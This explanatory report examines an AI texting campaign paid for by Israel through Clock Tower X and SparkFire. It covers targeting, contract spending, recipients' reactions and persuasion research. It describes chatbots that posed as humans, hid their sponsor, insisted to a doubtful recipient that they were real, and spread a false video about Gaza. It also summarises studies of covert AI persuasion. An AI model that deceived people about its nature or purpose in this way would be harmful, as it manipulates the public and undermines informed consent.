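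Campaigns usually segment an audience before contacting it, but AI texting also lets them do so afterwards. TelcoNews describes a system for political candidates that adds each text exchange to the voter's file, so that a campaign can base its segments on what people said instead of broad demographic assumptions. If SparkFire worked this way, the texts may have been a source of the segments that Clock Tower X had promised to deliver. This would also fit Parscale's stated aim of reporting responses to Israel. The senders would then have had little need to choose recipients carefully at the start, since they would have learned more from a wide mix of people.

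The contract's best-known audience term calls for 80 percent of the content to be for Generation Z. Ynetnews' *Israel to spend over half a billion shekels* gives the figure as "at least 80%". In Shaw's account, the term covers videos, graphics, audio and written pieces for platforms such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. It therefore doesn't mean that 80 percent of the people who got texts were young, or that anyone intended them to be. The later agreement that Clock Tower X filed in June 2026 has no audience terms.

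Parscale acknowledged to Time that one goal was to maintain support for Israel among young conservatives, according to Ynetnews. In a Pew poll from March 2026, cited by The Intercept, 57 percent of Republicans aged 18 to 49 had an unfavourable opinion of Israel. A text campaign designed for this group would have targeted Republicans under 50, and perhaps those with doubts about Israel.

### How the known recipients compare

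Few of the known recipients clearly match that description. Jessica matches it on politics, and Lachlan probably matches it on age. Chantel is a Christian, but she follows PBS and the Guardian, which would be unusual for a young conservative. Beth Surdut, the Jewish artist, told the Journal that she didn't want to discuss even "a cause I believe in" with an AI. Published accounts omit most recipients' ages and party affiliations, so some of the others may fit better.

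Many of the people in Cleveland-Stout's sample, though not all, were sceptical of Israel. A random mailing would have produced much the same result, because about 60 percent of American adults viewed Israel unfavourably by March, so the sample is not good evidence that the senders were looking for sceptics. It may also over-represent them. Someone who distrusts Israel is more likely to find such a text suspicious, save it and show it to a magazine that criticises US policy on Israel, while a supporter might have enjoyed the conversation and forgotten about it.

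The Spanish texts could be a better clue, depending on who used Spanish first. If the opening message was in Spanish, the senders probably had a list that recorded people's language or ethnicity, or guessed from surnames. If a recipient answered an English greeting in Spanish, the system may have switched to Spanish in response. Tom Carroll of Convos told Javaid that its bots respond "in any language". Cleveland-Stout mentions the Spanish texts but doesn't describe how those conversations began.

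### Where the phone numbers could have come from

Neither SparkFire nor Clock Tower X has disclosed how it selected people. The Journal reported that recipients who asked the sender were told their numbers came from publicly available sources. A chatbot could have made up that answer, or SparkFire could have written it in advance. Even if it is true, the numbers could have come from political or commercial lists, since both draw on public records.

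Each state that registers voters keeps a voter file with their names and addresses and, in many states, their party. The file also shows which elections each person voted in, but not whom they voted for. Commercial firms buy copies and match them with consumer records to add mobile numbers and estimates of traits such as religion or income. A campaign can then ask for the mobile numbers of, say, likely Republicans under 40 in Wisconsin. FullPAC, which sells political texting, obtains these files for its clients from outside providers and uses them to build lists and choose audiences.

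A mailing based on a voter file should reach registered voters and almost nobody else. The Forward found signs of this pattern just before the 2024 election, when people got texts from "Avi" that emphasised Kamala Harris's support for Israel. At least four of them had been registered to vote in Pennsylvania, a swing state. No one has published a similar check on the people who heard from Friends for Peace, though it would be simple to do. If several of them had never registered to vote, that would be strong evidence that the campaign didn't use a voter file.

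SparkFire probably had access to voter data by the summer of 2026. The political committee Jefferson Rising reported a payment to the company on 31 July as spending for or against a federal candidate, and such work usually starts from a list of voters. But SparkFire may not have used voter data in its work for Israel eight months earlier. John's greeting to Jessica didn't include her name, which a voter file would have supplied. This is only weak evidence that SparkFire didn't use one, since it may have left names out to make the greeting look less like a campaign text.

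**Data-broker lists.** Megan Iorio, the privacy lawyer, suggested to Cleveland-Stout that the campaign could be buying numbers from data brokers, which she said have "all sorts of marketing lists that profile and categorize people". A broker typically starts with an identifier such as a phone number or email address, adds records from shops, magazines, charities and apps that carry the same identifier, and sells lists of people who share a trait. Such lists would have let the senders choose people by interests that no voter register contains, such as reading Christian magazines or giving money to humanitarian charities.

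Recipients chosen this way should share some such interest, but the published cases are too few and too thinly described to show one. A purchase of the numbers might also appear in Clock Tower X's filings. The Intercept's account of the May filing mentions payments for polling, advertising, software and texting, but none to a data broker. However, SparkFire could have bought the numbers itself and included the cost in its fee, in which case Clock Tower X would have reported only the payment to SparkFire.

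**Lists from past campaigns.** Campaigns such as Trump's, which Parscale worked on, collect phone numbers from donors, volunteers and people who sign up for rallies, and often rent these lists to others afterwards. ABC News' *Brad Parscale helped Trump win in 2016 using Facebook ads* reports Parscale's claim that his company Campaign Nucleus could search large amounts of data to "find persuadable voters".

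If the numbers came from a Trump list, most recipients should be Trump supporters, and many should remember giving a Republican campaign their number. Jessica might be such a person. It is harder to explain why Chantel received a text, although old lists contain wrong numbers and numbers change owners. No published account mentions a recipient who recognised a connection with an earlier campaign. A Trump list might explain some of the texts, but probably not all of them.

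The senders could have chosen numbers almost at random. They could have generated the numbers by computer, as pollsters do when they dial random digits within working area codes, or bought a large list of mobile numbers and not filtered it. Texts to computer-generated numbers would reach children, shops, work phones and people who aren't US citizens, while texts to an ordinary consumer list would mostly reach adults. With either method, the recipients' opinions and home states should roughly match those of the whole country.

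This description fits the known recipients fairly well, but it would also fit people drawn from a voter file that wasn't filtered by party or age. Randomly generated numbers seem less likely, because SparkFire would have wasted many texts on numbers not in use when it could easily have bought lists of working ones.

Clock Tower X's own websites are another possible source of phone numbers, but an unlikely one for a mailing of this size. Paxpoint had a "Get Involved" link, shown in the filing that contains Fact Signal's article, which could have led to a form that collected numbers. But the site had very few visitors, and recipients described texts from strangers and did not mention signing up for anything.

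The phone numbers most likely came from a large purchased list, either a voter file or a consumer list, with little filtering by political views. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from a small number of recipients who came forward themselves. Phone carriers may have better evidence. US carriers vet companies that text in bulk from ordinary numbers and require them to register their campaigns, which FullPAC offers to help its clients do. A registration normally explains how recipients agreed to get the texts. If SparkFire or its supplier filed one for Friends for Peace, it has not come to light.

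### Show Faith by Works and Sniper Advertising

Reports on the texts often mention a plan to reach churchgoers through their phones, which was a separate project by another company, Show Faith by Works. The San Diego firm, founded by Chad Schnitger, filed its own contract with Israel in September 2025, also arranged through Havas. According to Poulson, it promised "The largest Geofencing and Christian Targeting campaign in US History". The firm claimed it could reach about four million people in the Southwest.

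Geofencing relies on the location data that many phone apps collect. An advertising company draws a boundary on a map, finds out which devices were inside it at a certain time, and later buys advertising space on those devices. Show Faith by Works planned to do this around major churches during worship, to "track attendees" and keep showing them ads for Israel. The method usually identifies a device by an advertising code, so the advertiser doesn't need the owner's phone number. The filing described ads, though Ynetnews makes geofencing sound like texting by writing that it "sends messages based on location".

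The plan upset many of the people it was meant to win over. The Quincy Institute reports that Canyon View Vineyard Church in Colorado called it "unsettling". A Baptist commission in Texas asked church leaders to sign a letter urging the Justice Department to ban foreign governments from such tracking. Schnitger replied that geofencing was a common marketing tool that everyone with a smartphone had experienced. He later dropped geofencing "due to security concerns" and put the money mainly into a travelling museum about Israel. The plan to target churchgoers therefore can't be why Chantel, who is a Christian, heard from "Matt".

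Sniper Advertising Services registered as an agent of Israel's tourism and foreign ministries in June 2026. Its filing describes an oral agreement for digital advertising that includes "curating audiences" and "cohort deployments", which sounds like the segmentation in Clock Tower X's contract. In *Entirely Unaware*, the blogger feralamerica traced Sniper to two owners and found that it resells the services of Refinition, a company in Austin, Texas, that has location data on hundreds of millions of mobile devices.

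Refinition's chief executive, Roger Heaston, told feralamerica in August that he hadn't known about Sniper's registration. He said Refinition was not running any campaigns with Sniper, and that only Refinition would carry out a campaign sold by a reseller. The blogger also found no advertising purchases in the accounts filed by Show Faith by Works. Heaston's statement covers only Refinition's work at the time, and Sniper could have used other suppliers. But Sniper registered seven months after the first texts went out, and its filing, as feralamerica describes it, contains nothing about text messages.

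## How much of the money went to the text messages?

SparkFire had received about $6.5 million by mid-May 2026, the latest date for which anyone has published a figure. That is about a seventh of the $45 million reported for Clock Tower X's contract, and much less than some of the coverage suggests. Ynetnews titled its summary of the Journal's investigation *$45 million for AI text messages*, although the article itself gives that sum as the value of the whole contract. *Israel Uses AI-Generated Messages in US Influence Campaign*, an entry in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to "tens of millions of dollars" spent on the messages. An AI model wrote the entry, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

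The Journal's own article did not make this mistake. Severns and colleagues called the texts "one piece of a more than $45 million contract".

### How the contract reached $46.5 million

The usual figure for the contract is $46.5 million, but none of the published agreements is for that amount. Clock Tower X has filed at least three sets of terms since September 2025, and the latest is by far the largest.

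The first agreement was worth $6 million and ran to 31 December 2025. Shaw reports that Parscale's firm was to add matching funds of its own, though later accounts of its finances don't mention any. Time magazine's report that Israel was paying $1.5 million a month seems to contradict the Journal's figure, but it almost certainly describes this first agreement, which had expired more than six months before the article appeared. Ynet's summary connects the monthly rate to the hiring of Clock Tower X in September, and $6 million over the four months from September to December is exactly $1.5 million a month.

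The second set of terms, in a filing of 26 December, raised the contract from $6 million to $9 million, according to both Poulson and Sludge. In late April, Axios wrote that Israel had paid the firm $9 million and had recently renewed the contract.

In the latest agreement, dated 2 June 2026, Clock Tower X and Havas set out seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, from April to October, totaling $31.5 million. April and May were already over by the date of the agreement. The blogger feralamerica treats this as a separate "$31.5 million contract", which is accurate for the June agreement alone.

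In its supplemental statement of 18 May, filed between the second and third agreements, Clock Tower X reported receiving over $15 million through Havas. Adding $15 million to the $31.5 million from the June agreement gives $46.5 million, the figure used by the Quincy Institute and in Responsible Statecraft's *Israel targets X users, right-wing media with $2 million ad push*. Neither source explains how it reached that figure, so this calculation is an inference, but the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The total would also fit the Journal's "more than $45 million", whereas the $9 million contract plus the June agreement would come to only $40.5 million.

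It is unclear why Clock Tower X had already received $15 million in May if the contract was worth $9 million until June. Some of the April and May payments could have arrived early, but adding one or two payments of $4.5 million to the $9 million gives $13.5 million or $18 million, not $15 million.

A simpler explanation is that the December filing added $9 million to the original $6 million, instead of raising the total to $9 million. The first agreement was about to run out, so Israel needed new terms for 2026. If the $9 million covered January to March, the monthly rate rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, then to $4.5 million. This is a guess, and it contradicts how Poulson and Sludge read the filing, but it accounts for both the $15 million and the $46.5 million.

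The total could also be too high, because adding the full June agreement would count twice any of the $15 million that was for work in April or May. There is no overlap if the accounts in Clock Tower X's first supplemental statement stop in mid-March, as they may, since that was six months after it registered. The Journal's figure for SparkFire "as of mid-May" suggests a later end date, unless the reporters used the filing date.

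The June agreement also shows only what Havas agreed to pay. No published record shows that it made all the payments through October.

### The other $45 million

Israel made a separate purchase of about $45 million in June 2025, three months before it hired Parscale. According to the Quincy Institute, the money bought advertising on Google, Meta and X under a contract that ran through December. The ads denied that people in Gaza were starving and showed well-stocked street markets there.

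This $45 million advertising purchase is not part of Parscale's $46.5 million contract, and nothing published connects it to SparkFire. The two are easy to confuse because the amounts are nearly the same, the Israeli government paid for both, and the ads made much the same claim as the video that "John" sent to Jessica. The ads and the texts also ran at the same time during the last two months of 2025.

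A $9.9 million contract with Targeted Communications, a public affairs company with Republican ties, is also separate, though the money came through Havas as well. Responsible Statecraft reports that the company spent nearly $2 million on X ads, $40,000 at the conservative site Breitbart, and $7,500 at the Daily Caller. The article mentions Parscale's texting only as a comparison.

### Where the first $15 million went

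Clock Tower X passed on about $13 million of the $15 million to other companies. Responsible Statecraft gives the main payments:

| Recipient | Amount | Work |
|---|---|---|
| SparkFire | About $6 million | AI texting |
| Portman Road Strategies | Just under $5 million | Media placement, consulting, polling and advertising |
| Salem Media Representatives | Over $500,000 | Advertising |
| Three Tech | Close to $500,000 | Not specified; the firm develops software |

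The Quincy Institute puts SparkFire's payments at "more than $6 million", and Ynetnews, summarising the Journal, puts them at $6.5 million. These figures and the Journal's probably come from the same filing, rounded differently. The calculations below use the Journal's figure because it is the most precise.

SparkFire received half of the money that Clock Tower X passed on, more than any other recipient. The texts were therefore a substantial part of the campaign, although Israel did not spend $45 million on them. In the campaign's first months, Clock Tower X paid more for AI conversations than it paid Mike Shields's Portman Road for advertising, polling and consulting combined. It paid SparkFire about 13 times as much as it paid Salem's subsidiary.

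Together the four companies received $12 million to $12.5 million. The remaining $500,000 to $1 million went to smaller recipients, including Parscale's own AI company, Eyesover.

About $2 million, or 13 percent of the receipts, stayed with Clock Tower X. Some of that may have been profit, but the firm could also have spent it on staff and offices or still owed it to suppliers. The Journal found Parscale's contract far larger than those of other Trump advisers working for foreign governments, who typically got tens of thousands of dollars a month, according to Ynetnews. Those advisers were mostly selling their own time and contacts, while most of Parscale's money went on to other firms, so the $2 million is a better comparison than the $15 million. That is still a large sum for six to eight months' work, and Parscale may have earned more through Eyesover.

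### What share went to SparkFire?

The $6.5 million is 14 percent of $46.5 million and about 43 percent of $15 million, but neither percentage is the final share.

The 14 percent figure compares payments made by mid-May with a total that runs to the end of October. If Havas pays the full amount, SparkFire's final share will be at least 14 percent, and higher if it received any more money after mid-May. Beth Surdut received her text in June, so the conversations were still going on, and Clock Tower X was probably still paying for them unless it had paid in advance.

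The 43 percent figure is fairer because it compares money spent with money received over the same period. But the later money may have gone to different things. The June agreement's label, "Digital Advertising," taken literally, leaves no money for texting. However, the schedule includes June, when the texts were still going out, so either the label must also cover texting or the money for SparkFire must have come from somewhere else.

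From the first texts in November to mid-May, SparkFire received about $1 million a month. At that rate, it would have received about $12 million by the end of October, or 26 percent of the contract. If it had instead kept its 43 percent share as the contract grew, it would have received about $20 million. The OECD's "tens of millions" would be close to the truth only in the second case, and even then it would have been wrong when the Journal's report came out in July. Both of these rough projections assume that the texts continued until October, which no one has established.

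Payments to SparkFire also only approximate the cost of the texts. SparkFire's fee may have covered phone numbers, data analysis or other services, but some of the texting costs may be in other firms' bills. Portman Road's polling could have been used to choose the messages' arguments, and Clock Tower X paid separately for the videos and websites that the senders linked to.

The next supplemental statement should give a better total. The U.S. Department of Justice's list of Clock Tower X's filings runs to 2 August 2026, and the only supplemental statement on it is from May. The list also shows an amendment filed on 14 July, but not what the firm changed. Supplemental statements are due every six months, so another should have followed in the autumn, but no journalist has yet reported on one.

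### What did it cost to reach one person?

No one has published how many people got the texts, so the cost per person depends on the assumed audience size. The table below divides $6.5 million by four possible audience sizes. The smallest, 500,000, is consistent with the earlier estimate of a few hundred thousand recipients.

The last two columns use Vector Political's rates for replies (5 to 10 percent) and for long exchanges (10 to 20 percent of those who reply). SparkFire's rates may have been quite different.

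| Assumed audience | Cost per person texted | Cost per person who replied | Cost per conversation of ten or more texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | $13.00 | $130 to $260 | $650 to $2,600 |
| 1 million | $6.50 | $65 to $130 | $325 to $1,300 |
| 5 million | $1.30 | $13 to $26 | $65 to $260 |
| 10 million | $0.65 | $6.50 to $13 | $33 to $130 |

The largest audience, ten million people, is hard to reconcile with the Journal's report of "millions" of texts. Reaching that many people would take at least ten million texts, and a reporter who knew of that many would probably have written "tens of millions" or given the number. If the audience was one million or fewer, Israel was paying at least $65 for each person who replied, including those who replied only to complain or opt out.

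Those prices may be easier to justify for a long conversation than for a single text message, because a conversation can hold someone's attention for longer than most advertisements do. Jessica texted with John for three days. Whether such an exchange is worth $325 or more depends on what it achieved. Clock Tower X's contract included "sentiment movement" as a measure, but neither the firm nor Israel has published a cost for each person whose opinion changed.

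Israel has since asked another contractor for a figure of that kind. Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*, reports a $500,000 agreement with Starboard, a Virginia marketing firm that sells access to a database of what it says are more than 25 million verified conservatives. Starboard signed it on 13 October 2026 with LDRS Group, a Tel Aviv company acting for Israel. The 120-day project starts with choosing an audience and taking a baseline measurement, then combines steady content with polling and sentiment analysis. Starboard must deliver, among other results, a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", which Shaw takes to mean the cost of changing one person's views on Israel.

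This pilot's budget is about one-thirteenth of what SparkFire had received by mid-May. A similar baseline for the texts would have let Israel calculate what it was getting for its $6.5 million. Without one, even exact figures for spending and recipients would show only how much Israel paid to contact each person.

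## How did recipients respond?

Most recipients probably didn't respond. Neither SparkFire nor Clock Tower X has published reply or opt-out rates, but at the rates Vector Political reports for its own texts, at least nine in ten people would have left the greeting unanswered. No journalist has published an interview with someone who didn't reply. Nearly all the known reactions come from people who wrote back. Six of them have given at least a first name. The rest are unnamed people in the exchanges that Cleveland-Stout collected and some who posted comments online.

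### People who answered in earnest

Chantel's reply is the most personal one described in print. She told "Matt" from Partners in Peace how her father's military service had shaped her views. She told Cleveland-Stout that she wasn't sure whether Matt was a bot or a human. The texts' compassionate tone, which The Intercept noted, may help explain why she confided in him anyway.

The conversation doesn't seem to have won Chantel over. She is sceptical of Israel, and told Cleveland-Stout that she found its attempts to justify "genocidal actions" "fascinating and disturbing". But she had answered Matt's questions fully and shared some family history, so she would count as a success if the campaign were judged by how much recipients were willing to say.

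Jessica was also sincere during her three days of texting with "John", though she had wondered at the start whether she would regret it. Cleveland-Stout doesn't report whether she regretted it or what she thought of Israel by the end.

### Confusion about the sender

Most of the people in Cleveland-Stout's report didn't know who was texting them or why. Lachlan, the student in Indiana, got a link to an Allies for Peace video and thought he might be messaging "some Israeli guy". He was right about the country, but a government and its contractors were behind the messages, not a private person. That mistake could affect how someone reads the messages, because a private person defending his own country is only giving his opinion. The first video on the Allies for Peace channel ends with a notice naming Clock Tower X and Israel. If Lachlan's video had the same notice, he could have learned who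 was behind the messages by watching to the end, or he may have seen the notice and based his guess on it.

Other recipients mistakenly thought they had identified the sender. During the campaign's first weeks, anyone who looked up Partners in Peace could find a real programme with that name. The Nobel Peace Center's *Partners in Peace* describes it as a project with the National Collegiate Honors Council, an American association for university honours education. Students and teachers study how Nobel Peace Prize winners have tried to bring people together. According to Western Connecticut State University's announcement, *Kathwari Honors Students Anja Westenberg & Patrick Keegan Accepted* (2026), the autumn 2026 programme consists of weekly online sessions, a conference in New Orleans and a trip to Oslo for the award of the Peace Prize.

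Some recipients thought the council was texting them about Israel. A representative told Cleveland-Stout that the council had received an influx of phone calls about the messages but had no connection to them. The council did not say how many people called or whether they were angry or curious.

These calls are useful evidence because they came from people who had not gone to the press but were puzzled or bothered enough by the texts to look up a phone number and call. The mix-up may have helped the campaign with other recipients, since a search that led to the Nobel Peace Center would have made Matt look respectable. Nothing suggests that the senders chose the name for this reason, and it is generic enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

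After the senders switched to the name Friends for Peace in mid-December 2025, recipients who searched for it were less likely to find the honours programme, but they learned no more about the real sender.

### Suspicion, tests and jokes

Nate lives in Frisco, which Cleveland-Stout places in California, although the large city of that name is in Texas. When he demanded sources, "Tom" sent him to Allyvia, a poor source because it is one of the campaign's own websites. However, the notice on the site gave Nate a way to find out who was behind the messages. "It's important that Americans know by who and why they are being influenced," he told Cleveland-Stout. Nate was objecting to concealment, and he might have been satisfied if the first text had plainly disclosed who was paying.

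Other recipients may have pressed harder and got further, since one sender did acknowledge the backing of Clock Tower X and Israel.

According to Ynetnews, Beth Surdut told the sender who texted her in June, "I don't think you're a real person", and he tried to convince her that he was. She grew more suspicious when she couldn't find a website for the group. She also said she wouldn't want to talk to an AI even about a cause she believed in, so a chatbot that was openly labelled and named its sponsor would still have put her off. If many people feel as she does, the method could alienate recipients who already agree with the message, which might hurt the campaign more than failing to persuade someone like Chantel.

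Bedor, the software engineer whom "Emma" texted, was more amused than offended. He tested her with absurd replies, then tried to find out who she worked for. The notice on Allyvia named Clock Tower X, and that firm's FARA registration led him to Parscale and Havas, and from Havas to Israel. He drew a diagram of the organisations involved and still found it "all pretty confusing". His account doesn't mention SparkFire, because neither the notice nor the registration would have led him to it.

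Another recipient, posting anonymously on a forum, described a similar search that also led to Parscale's contract with the Israeli Foreign Ministry. Both recipients had links from the sender to work from. Someone who became suspicious at the greeting and stopped there had only a first name, an unfamiliar number and the name of a group that didn't seem to exist.

Commenters under the YouTube video "Tunnels" were suspicious too. The top comment reads, "I got this from a scam text too. Lmao." The suspicion was reasonable, since fraudsters often begin with a friendly question from an unknown number and, according to a Georgetown Law brief that Cleveland-Stout cites, frequently use internet-based numbers like the campaign's. But none of the published exchanges includes a request for money or account details, which suggests that the texts looked like a scam but had a different purpose.

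The commenters had presumably opened the link, as the sender wanted. YouTube's view count doesn't distinguish interested viewers from people who came to laugh. The comments show that suspicion extended beyond the recipients who spoke to *Responsible Statecraft*, although anyone can post under a video and some commenters may never have received a text.

Irritation is less common in these accounts than the news coverage might suggest. WBUR describes phones as "flooded" with texts, but the six named recipients each describe a single conversation, and none is quoted complaining about the number of messages. People who were merely annoyed may have replied "stop" or deleted the text, and so had little to tell a reporter. Some of the online mockery comes from people who were reacting to the Journal's story and don't say they got a text, so it is evidence of how the public saw the campaign, not of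 how recipients responded.

### Why these people cannot stand for all recipients

No published account quotes a recipient who welcomed the messages or changed their mind because of them. The texts may have persuaded nobody, but the accounts may also be unrepresentative, since most became public only because someone replied, saved the conversation, found it strange and showed it to a reporter.

People who ignored the greeting had no conversation to share, and those who were satisfied with theirs may never have learned that it was newsworthy. People persuaded by the texts might not have noticed that their views had changed, or might not want to admit it after learning that the Israeli government had paid for the texts.

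Even a small difference in willingness to contact a reporter could make an evenly split audience look hostile. As an invented example, suppose that 30,000 people replied, and that half liked the conversation and half disliked it. If one in 500 of those who disliked it contacted a reporter, but only one in 5,000 of those who liked it did, the reporter would hear from 30 critics and three supporters.

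Not everyone in Cleveland-Stout's sample was sceptical of Israel, yet his report doesn't quote anyone who supported it. It made sense for him to quote people who felt misled, since his subject was a concealed sponsor, but the article doesn't show how a supporter of Israel reacted to John.

Interviews can also mix people's reactions to the texts with their reactions to learning who sent them. Before Nate talked about Americans being influenced, Cleveland-Stout may have told him that an Israeli government contractor was probably behind Tom's messages. Chantel may also have been told this before commenting on Israel. Bedor's post and the YouTube comments are less prone to this problem because they weren't answers to a reporter's questions. However, Bedor had also traced the sender before he published, and someone who blogs about a text message is not a typical recipient.

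Of these reactions, confusion about the sender is the most likely to have been widespread. John's greeting to Jessica didn't say who was paying, and other people who got a similar one would have had no more information about the sender than Lachlan did, whatever they thought of Israel. There is no similar reason to assume Chantel's openness or Surdut's dislike of talking to an AI was typical.

SparkFire should have much better evidence. A company that honours opt-out requests has to record them so it can stop texting those people. Its records would show how many people replied, how many asked it to stop, and how long the others continued before they stopped replying.

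Complaints to the Federal Communications Commission, which publishes data on unwanted calls and texts, might provide independent evidence of how recipients responded. Like the press accounts, they would over-represent annoyed people. But if SparkFire disclosed how many people it had texted, anyone could calculate what share had complained.

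## Did the messages change anyone's mind?

SparkFire advertises a 45 percent conversion rate for its AI conversations. This is the only published figure directly relevant to whether its texts persuade people, and it is too vague to show that they do.

### What the 45 percent could mean

The figure comes from the May 2026 article in which Cleveland-Stout and Sweet identified SparkFire. They call it a boast and say it suggests that "almost half of the recipients were persuaded". But they don't say which client's campaign produced it or what SparkFire counted as a conversion.

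If SparkFire's reply rate is anything like the 5 to 10 percent that Vector Political gave Javaid, at least nine in ten recipients would never have had a conversation, so conversations can't have persuaded almost half of them. In marketing, a conversion is any action the sender wants, such as clicking a link, joining a mailing list or giving money. People can do all of these without changing their opinion.

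The 45 percent figure may not come from the texts about Israel either. It could come from SparkFire's work for an earlier customer, but not from its texts in the Texas Senate race. The political committee Jefferson Rising paid SparkFire for those texts two months after the figure appeared in print.

The share of people who favor US support for Israel depends heavily on whom the company counts. In an invented example, SparkFire texts 1,000 people and 50 reply. Of those, 20 stay long enough for "John" to ask whether the US should support Israel, and nine say yes. Those nine are 45% of the people asked but 0.9% of the people texted.

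| Group the company counts | Calculation | "Conversion rate" |
|---|---|---|
| People who answered the final question | 9 of 20 | 45 percent |
| People who replied at all | 9 of 50 | 18 percent |
| People texted | 9 of 1,000 | 0.9 percent |

All three rates describe the same campaign accurately, and a company selling its services has every reason to advertise the highest.

Other companies' figures have the same problem. CMOtech, a marketing trade site, reports results from aKillion and Subtext, two companies that sell political texting together. In one campaign they sent nearly 71,000 texts. About 1,400 of them, or 2 percent, got a response, and nearly 14 percent of the people who engaged became donors. That is at most 200 donors, or about three for every 1,000 texts. The companies also advertise a peak response rate of 4.77 percent as nearly five times the industry standard. If the standard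 is about 1 percent, as this implies, Vector's 5 to 10 percent is unusually high.

Even the lowest rate in the table may not reflect any persuasion. Some of the nine people may have supported Israel before John wrote to them. Others may have said yes to be polite or to end the conversation, while people who disagreed had already stopped replying.

A control group would show how much of the agreement John's arguments caused. John would ask similar people, chosen at random, the same final question without arguing first. If eight of 20 also said yes, his arguments would account for only one of the nine yes answers. A campaign with a 45 percent conversion rate would then have persuaded one person in 1,000.

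### What experiments have found

Experiments with control groups show that AI can change opinions in a text conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked online participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a person who argued for it. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

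The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The increase over the control was 6.9 points for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite debaters, including four world champions. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

That 48 percent is close to SparkFire's 45 percent, so SparkFire's figure is believable if it describes people who finished a conversation. It would still overstate the share who were persuaded, because some people answer differently when asked again, even without a conversation in between.

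The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, and it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it made about 12 such claims per conversation. Its effect fell by roughly four points, to the level of debaters who had practised against the AI.

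The limited AI is the better comparison for SparkFire, because John's greeting to Jessica was 26 words long and "Emma" sometimes took hours to reply. For people who had a full conversation, an effect of about 10 points is therefore more realistic than 13. The videos may have made up some of the difference, since they could contain many more claims than a text.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that true and false claims were about equally persuasive, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The video that claimed images of starvation in Gaza were fabricated could therefore have persuaded some people, even though its central claim was false.

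Most of the effect wore off. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the proposals a second time. Among them, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate test, the AI had raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, but about four and a half months later the AI had no detectable effect on a new decision about giving. If the effect of the texts about Israel faded at a similar rate, most of the opinions that changed in January would have changed back by the autumn.

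*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared AI with standard campaign ads. In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, the seven models tested were more persuasive than the ads. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Nobody has identified the model behind SparkFire's texts, so it is hard to know which result applies to them.

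None of these experiments focused on Israel. Many Americans have followed the war in Gaza for years, so their opinions about it may be harder to shift than opinions about a policy they have rarely considered. The British results offer slight support for this, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

Research on political texting is older, but much of it concerns voting. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which text conversations with volunteers had "measurable effects on voter behavior". Reminding a supporter to vote is much easier than changing a critic's mind. The early results may also be out of date. Jessica Alter, who chairs a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, told Javaid that political texts worked until campaigns overused them.

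### Strangers who hadn't agreed to talk

The participants in these experiments had signed up, usually for pay, and expected to finish a conversation, whereas Jessica got an unexpected text from a stranger. Most people who get such texts don't answer.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) divides persuasion into two steps, first receiving a message and then accepting it. Its own survey experiment secured the first step by requiring participants to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds. They could spend up to 500 seconds with a chatbot that argued about the minimum wage, immigration or transgender rights. SparkFire had no way to keep anyone on the page. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, calls getting people to engage with a bot at all a high bar in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

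Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a less artificial situation by giving 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. They randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group's chatbot quietly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

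Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the one open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because in ordinary life a chatbot can't force anyone into an open conversation like that.

The texts about Israel fall between these two cases. John's messages hid who was paying for them, but they raised the subject and argued about it openly, so a recipient who kept replying had something close to the conversation that produced the 21-point effect. Recipients who didn't keep replying had less exposure than the eight-week group, who were at least using their chatbot for other things.

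These results allow a rough estimate of how many people the texts persuaded. At Vector's rates, 5 to 20 of every 1,000 people texted would exchange ten or more messages, about the length of a typical conversation in the British experiment. If those exchanges had the full 21-point effect, they would change the minds of one to four people per 1,000, or about 500 to 2,100 people if 500,000 were texted. Based on the $6.5 million SparkFire had received by mid-May, the cost would be roughly $3,100 to $12,400 per person persuaded.

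The estimate could be too high or too low. Shorter exchanges would add some converts, and a larger audience would lower the cost per convert. But 21 points is a generous assumption for short texts from a stranger, Vector's rates may be higher than SparkFire's, and most of the effect would probably fade within a year.

### Did hiding the sender help?

Concealing their purpose may have made the texts more persuasive, at least until recipients became suspicious. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them before. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by at least two points. Labelling the chatbot as AI made little difference. John told Jessica that he was "gathering views", which gave her no warning that he meant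 to persuade her.

It is less clear that posing as a person made John more persuasive. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Tomaino thinks this is because people see little point in trying to change a machine's mind.

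Experiments described in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* support the same conclusion. When people thought an opposing view came from an AI, they were more open to it and felt less hostile towards the other side.

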